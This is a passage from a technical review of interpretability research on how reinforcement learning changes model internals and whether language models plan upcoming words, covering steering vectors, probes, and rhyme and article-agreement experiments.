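Some studies do find a feature specific to RL. For example, *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traces a model's use of external tools to one feature. However, its crosscoders reserve part of the dictionary for each model, so finding a feature in the RL model's part doesn't rule out a similar direction in the base model.

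### Steering a base model towards its reasoning version

If RL mainly teaches a model when to use its existing skills, an outside signal that supplies the timing should make the base model reason better. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models. The team sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that type of sentence when added to its hidden state.

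The base model then wrote the answers while the reasoning model ran alongside. Where their predictions for the next token differed, the reasoning model's hidden state determined which vector to add. The table shows percent accuracy on 500 competition problems for three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Base with steering | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
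|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

On average over three mathematics tests, steering closed 76% of the gap for the four RL models and about 8% for the four distilled models, which were trained by SFT on another model's answers. (The paper gives 11%, which matches the average over two of the tests.) For the RL models, steering changed only 5% to 12% of the tokens. In two RL pairs, steering with random vectors of the same length as the learned ones made the base model worse than no steering.

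This is good evidence that the base models could already carry out many of the steps, but it doesn't show that RL teaches only timing. On the competition problems, steering closed 95% of the gap in the smallest RL pair, but only 50% and 60% in the two largest. The larger RL models may have learned something that a few vectors can't supply. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the low figures for distilled models could reflect limits in how they trained the vectors.

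Training can also give an existing feature a new use. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a model abandons one approach and tries another. They ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B on text written by its distilled reasoning version and computed a direction from the base model's hidden states shortly before each backtrack. Adding this direction made the reasoning model backtrack more, but not the base model. The matching direction from the reasoning model had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the base model's direction.

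The base model therefore represented something relevant to backtracking, and fine-tuning taught the model to use it. The direction was also active in many places where the model did not backtrack, so it is at most part of the mechanism. This reasoning model learned by next-token training on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the result isn't specific evidence about the effects of reward.

### Separating the reward from the rest of training

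The same problem affects a theory of why rewards should change hidden states over time. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding the whole answer favours sticking with one strategy, whereas next-token training doesn't. They grouped hidden states at the ends of sentences into a few recurring modes and measured how often a model stayed in the same mode from one sentence to the next. This rate rose from 0.70 to 0.82 for Llama-8B and from 0.74 to 0.79 for the 32-billion-parameter pair, but barely changed for the other two pairs. Three of the four reasoning models were distilled, and the fourth, QwQ, had both kinds of training. Each model also wrote its own answers, so differences in the text could explain the differences in hidden states.

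The table lists what else changed in the main comparisons.

| Study | What it compares | What differs besides the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | RL and SFT from one base, same questions | Who wrote the answers; learning rate |
| Park and colleagues | RL and SFT from one base, same dataset | Who wrote the answers |
| Venhoff and colleagues, 32B models | RL and distilled models from one base | Training data; amount of training |
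| Ward and colleagues | Base and distilled model | No RL model included |
| Harrasse and colleagues | Base and mostly distilled models | No model with RL alone; text and length of answers |

None of these isolates the objective. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) comes closer, though it measures accuracy rather than internal representations. It compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and uses them for next-token training. Both methods learn from the model's own answers to the same questions. GRPO scored 10.9 points higher on the test problems (interval 6.7 to 15.1), and 7.7 points higher when the fine-tuning repeated its sampling. On problems unlike the training set, GRPO's lead over fine-tuning without repeated sampling was 3.0 points, which could be due to chance.

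Wang and colleagues' theorem implies that the two methods would be the same with fresh samples at every step and a 0-or-1 reward, so they differ only in how often the model samples and whether wrong answers push probabilities down. Running crosscoders on both models, with matched learning rates and the same evaluation text, would show whether those differences change which features form.

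## Signs of planning inside trained models

Many researchers look for planning in a single trained model, rather than comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The model has usually been pretrained to predict the next token and then tuned. Researchers often find words it has not yet written in its internal representations, and in some models, changing the representation of such a word also changes the text leading up to it. The evidence for this effect is solid over one or two tokens but much patchier over a whole line of verse.

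### Reading later words from one hidden state

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much information a single hidden state of the open model GPT-J-6B contains about tokens beyond the next one. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The researchers tried to recover "York" from the hidden state at "in".

"Future Lens" (Pal et al., 2023) tests whether a single hidden state in GPT-J can be used to predict tokens beyond the next one. One method trains linear maps to predict the later token directly. Another inserts the hidden state into an unrelated text and lets GPT-J continue from there. The most successful version replaced the unrelated text with ten vectors trained to bring out the upcoming tokens. It recovered the token after the next one more than 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a table of common token pairs. Accuracy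 was highest for hidden states from the middle layers, whereas the next token is easiest to read at the last layer.

Two features of the test inflate the 48% accuracy. Pal and colleagues used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The run with the pasted hidden state also receives the tokens in between. By the time it has to produce "York", its input already contains "New", and GPT-J could often finish that phrase whatever hidden state it received. The linear maps don't receive those tokens, and they beat the table of token pairs by a much smaller margin.

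Even if a probe perfectly predicted a model's later tokens from its activations, that would not show planning, since a probe could do the same for a model that merely counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Predictable text contains many such cases. When Rofin and colleagues trained a look-ahead map on Gemma 2, it relied mostly on features that matter for the next token.

The signal fades quickly in less predictable text. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict upcoming tokens from the hidden states of Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models as the models continued passages from the Pile. Accuracy fell with each token further ahead, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from word frequency. The probes had little training data, though. The one for Gemma-3-27B had about 1.4 billion weights and roughly 100,000 training tokens, so it could easily have missed a weak signal.

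Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for properties of a whole answer instead of single tokens. They ran eight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, four base models and their tuned versions, and trained small nonlinear probes on the hidden states of the prompt. Before the model had written anything, the probes could predict, better than chance:

- the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps;
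- which animal would appear in a story, and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning;
- whether the answer would be correct, and whether the model would side with the facts on a disputed statement.

The probes also worked on datasets they were not trained on, though less well. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan part of their answers as soon as they have processed the prompt. But a probe could predict many of these properties from the prompt alone. A hard mathematics problem needs more steps than an easy one, so a probe that detects difficulty will predict the number of steps even if the model has no plan.

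Hanna and Ameisen tested the story result by intervention. They gave a model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence with a new animal. On Llama-3-8B, the only model both groups used, their probes predicted the animal about as well as Dong and colleagues' probes had. They then replaced the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time and usually kept the original. The hidden states the probes had read from therefore had little effect on the choice, though the information that decides the animal may be at earlier tokens, which they did not change.

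*Before the Choice* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in work on routes a model could have taken but didn't. A probe may recover a valid alternative from a hidden state because the state encodes how the environment is laid out, because the model has worked out where that alternative leads, or because the probe itself has learned to reconstruct it. All three can be true at once. The paper credits Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) with evidence that, in several tasks, models keep information about correct continuations they don't use.

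### A rhyme word at the line break

Rhyming verse allows a stricter test, because a writer who thinks of the rhyme early will build the line towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, finishes couplets. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Haiku's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, few of which are active at any moment. This let them trace an output back through the features that contributed to it, then check the result by changing those features in Haiku itself.

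Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced the choice of "rabbit" to the line break, where the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before Haiku wrote any of the second line. They had expected to find that the model chose "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line.

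They then suppressed both features and injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at each position in the prompt in turn. Only the change at the line break affected the last word. The middle of the line gave stronger evidence of planning. The "rabbit" features at the line break also promoted the word "like", through features for comparisons. When "rabbit" was suppressed, Haiku wrote a different transition that suited "habit".

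In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time. Some of the new lines lead up to the word naturally. After a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the meadow makes the colour fit. Others don't, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a limerick about a bot named Claude. The 70% figure covers only the last word, so it doesn't measure how often the rest of the line adapted.

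Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some, or Haiku does not always plan. They present their cases as proofs that a mechanism exists. They also say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The carrot couplet therefore shows that a language model can choose a rhyme early and write towards it, but not how often this happens.

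### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the Haiku result into a definition of latent planning with two conditions, both of which a representation must meet. The first is forward planning, in which the model's internal representation of a word or concept causes it to write that word at least two tokens later. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word. The early "Austin" at the word "Texas" meets the first condition at most, so it doesn't count as latent planning.

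They tested Qwen-3 models, an open family from China, on three tasks in which a short word has to agree with a later one.

| Task | Prompt | Next word | Planned word | Smallest model that reliably gives the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 14 billion parameters |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 8 billion |
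| el/la (Spanish) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) | none |

When choosing between "a" and "an", the two smallest models always chose "a", the more common article. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes chose "an", and the one with 14 billion correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. The smaller models could often predict the coming noun. Given the right article, those above 4 billion parameters produced the intended noun more than 80% of the time. When choosing between "is" and "are", small models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb. They did not use the later word to choose the earlier one.

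Hanna and Ameisen then looked for planning features, using transcoders for each layer. A feature qualified if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either raised the probability of the planned word or responded strongly to texts containing it. They ran two interventions:

1. Where a model had chosen the right article, they set its planning features to zero. The probability of "an" fell, while that of "a" hardly changed.
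2. Where a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. The one-sided effect makes sense because "a" is the default, so the noun matters only when it requires "an". This default also explains the partial success of the mid-sized models. When they wrongly chose "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded.

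Planning features such as "accountant" influence the choice of article mostly through other features that promote a particular article. Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly, perhaps because the two words often appear together. When they boosted the planning features again while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, but that is hard to apply to "there is 1 dog".

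The Spanish task failed for a different reason. The models had few planning features for the nouns, and changing those had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish. In Chinese, which these models handle well, nouns require a matching measure word before them, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping the planning features between ten test sentences produced the expected measure word in 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest.

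In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) traced the choice between "a" and "an" in three tuned models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They found one direction in the models' token embeddings that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from the rest. A classifier they trained on regular words was right on 129 of 132 exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", whose spelling is misleading.

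They then invented tokens that differed only along this direction and placed them in a Chinese sentence for the model to translate. Moving a token along the direction switched the model's preferred article from "a" to "an", although the model had never seen the token with either. Using the methods of Pal and colleagues, they also found that the models predict the word after the article when choosing the article, and base the choice on that word's sound.

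These models have far fewer than the 14 billion parameters that Qwen-3 needed. A likely reason is that a sentence to translate already contains the noun, whereas the model must infer it from a description such as "someone who handles financial records". If so, the size at which this kind of planning appears depends partly on how hard it is to identify the planned word in time.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

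The agreement tasks span only a word or two. To look for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 opening lines on 43 topics and had the Qwen-3 models complete the couplets. The largest models produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

In the larger models, the rhyme mostly had little effect on the second line until near its end. Features for "almost at the end of a line" then became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, where attention picked up features for the sound of the rhyme. These features raised the probability of a matching word.

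As with Haiku, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and injected the rhyme features from another poem. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the researchers' definition of forward planning. The words between the intervention and the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling would explain.

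Hanna and Ameisen then checked whether the changed words helped the model reach the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the rewritten line and from the original, and had the model finish both while they kept injecting the new rhyme. It reached the new rhyme equally often from either line, so the changed words had not helped. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models show little backward planning in couplets.

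Some couplets showed signs of shorter-range planning. A feature for a particular word, such as "night", became active a few words early, just before a phrase like "in the night". Injecting such features into the middle of children's stories sometimes made the largest model write a phrase that led up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Only about 10% of its outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

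### Which models use the line break

Haiku planned its rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui looked for the same behavior in open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Their probes predicted the rhyme word more accurately from the hidden state at the line break than from the first word of the second line, at least in the largest model of each family. In Gemma-3, the difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

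To see whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the hidden state at one position from one run into the other and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme. The table gives the percentage that switched when they replaced the hidden states in every layer at once.

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
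|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break. Replacing a single layer there redirected up to 63% of its outputs. The rhyme word controls the ending up to about layer 30, and the line break controls it after that. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break, and replacing only what they copied redirected 57% of outputs. When Ma and Rui replaced the hidden states at the rhyme word with ones from an unrelated sentence, there was almost no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the redirection rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, but the contrast with the other models is too large for either to matter.

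The other models attend back to the rhyme word when they have to produce a rhyme. In the larger ones, the rhyme can still be decoded at the line break, perhaps only because that position also attends to the word before the break.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more optimistic conclusion, claiming that implicit planning is universal, even in the smallest models. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they subtracted the average hidden state at the end of lines with one sound from the average for the other. They added this difference, multiplied by 1.5, at a single token and let the model write the second line. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models, and only the weakest rhymers produced the new rhyme much less often than they normally rhymed. Adding it at the line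 break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which agrees with Ma and Rui.

Steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence for planning. It changes the model's record of how that line ended, so even a model that looked up the rhyme at the last moment would end the second line differently. A regeneration test gives stronger evidence. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the second line from what was left. For example, given "And stood for years, enduring every", a model should produce a word like "trick" more often if it had planned the line around that rhyme. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and the effect was about as strong for the new rhyme in lines written under steering.

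This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who found almost no such preference in Qwen-3. But they left the first line in place and kept injecting the new rhyme, and a model with that much help can rhyme after almost any line, which would hide a small preference. Maar and colleagues removed that help, so their test is more sensitive. It may also be sensitive to subject matter. "Night", "light" and "bright" share a theme as well as a sound, so a second line about darkness would lean towards that rhyme even if the model had not planned a rhyme while writing it.

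In a second experiment, Maar and colleagues used questions whose answers take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering at the question mark towards the other noun changed both the noun and the article before it in all 23 models. But the steering vector is the difference between two whole hidden states, so it could carry the article as well as the noun. Hanna and Ameisen's interventions on separate features are better at distinguishing the article from the noun.

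Small models have not reproduced the Haiku result. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the carrot couplet to the tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" influenced the output only at the last token, so the paper found no planning in this example.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran a broader test on four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. As in Haiku, changing features had a large effect at one position and almost none elsewhere. But that position was next to the word the model was about to write, not at the line break. Changing random features also had the largest effect there, though a much smaller one, which suggests that changes at that position simply have the shortest route to the output.

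When Jacopin injected a rhyme word at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the word opened the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme six words later did not change. He had found his features by searching for ones that promote particular words, which could miss a plan stored in some other form. So he also replaced the whole hidden state at the line break, in every layer, with one from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. He interprets this as a limit on where the Haiku result applies, not as a refutation.

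### Size, tuning and the missing comparison

Larger models plan more in most of these studies, but size alone doesn't determine whether a model plans. Gemma2 9B uses the line break, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. Ma and Rui do not settle whether architecture or training makes Gemma-3-27B different. The myopia gap also grew with size in the Pythia runs, but the two trends may have different causes.

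Comparisons between base and tuned models give suggestive but mixed evidence about how training affects planning. Maar and colleagues found that tuned models rhyme better, respond more strongly to steering and score higher on most planning measures. Dong and colleagues' probes also worked better on tuned models, especially for predicting answer length. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, however, base Qwen-3 models were slightly better at choosing "an", while tuned ones were much better at choosing "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, since the a/an task resembles ordinary text and the is/are task involves arithmetic, which tuning emphasises. Tuning often changes the objective as well as the data, so these comparisons can't show which change caused the differences.

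Some of these models may not have been pretrained only to predict the next token. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* lists Qwen3 among the model families with multi-token heads. If the versions tested here had such heads during pretraining, their planning features could come partly from training on predicting further ahead.

Interventions also don't show which part of the training signal produced a plan. If the rhyme information at Gemma-3-27B's line break helps the model choose the first word of the new line, it could be a breadcrumb. If it helps only with later words, it must come from pre-caching or circuit sharing. Ma and Rui counted changed rhymes, so their figures don't separate these cases. Measuring how much the same replacement affects the choice of first word would be a start, though it would still describe the finished model, not its training.

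Hanna and Ameisen hypothesize that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on a model to plan than teacher forcing does. Under teacher forcing, a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a" still sees the correct "an" in its input, so it is penalized for only one token. A model that learns from its own answers has to continue from the mistake. None of the inspection studies tests this hypothesis. A test would require running the same replacement experiments on models that share an architecture and data but differ in objective, like those that Teoh, Mahajan and their colleagues pretrained.
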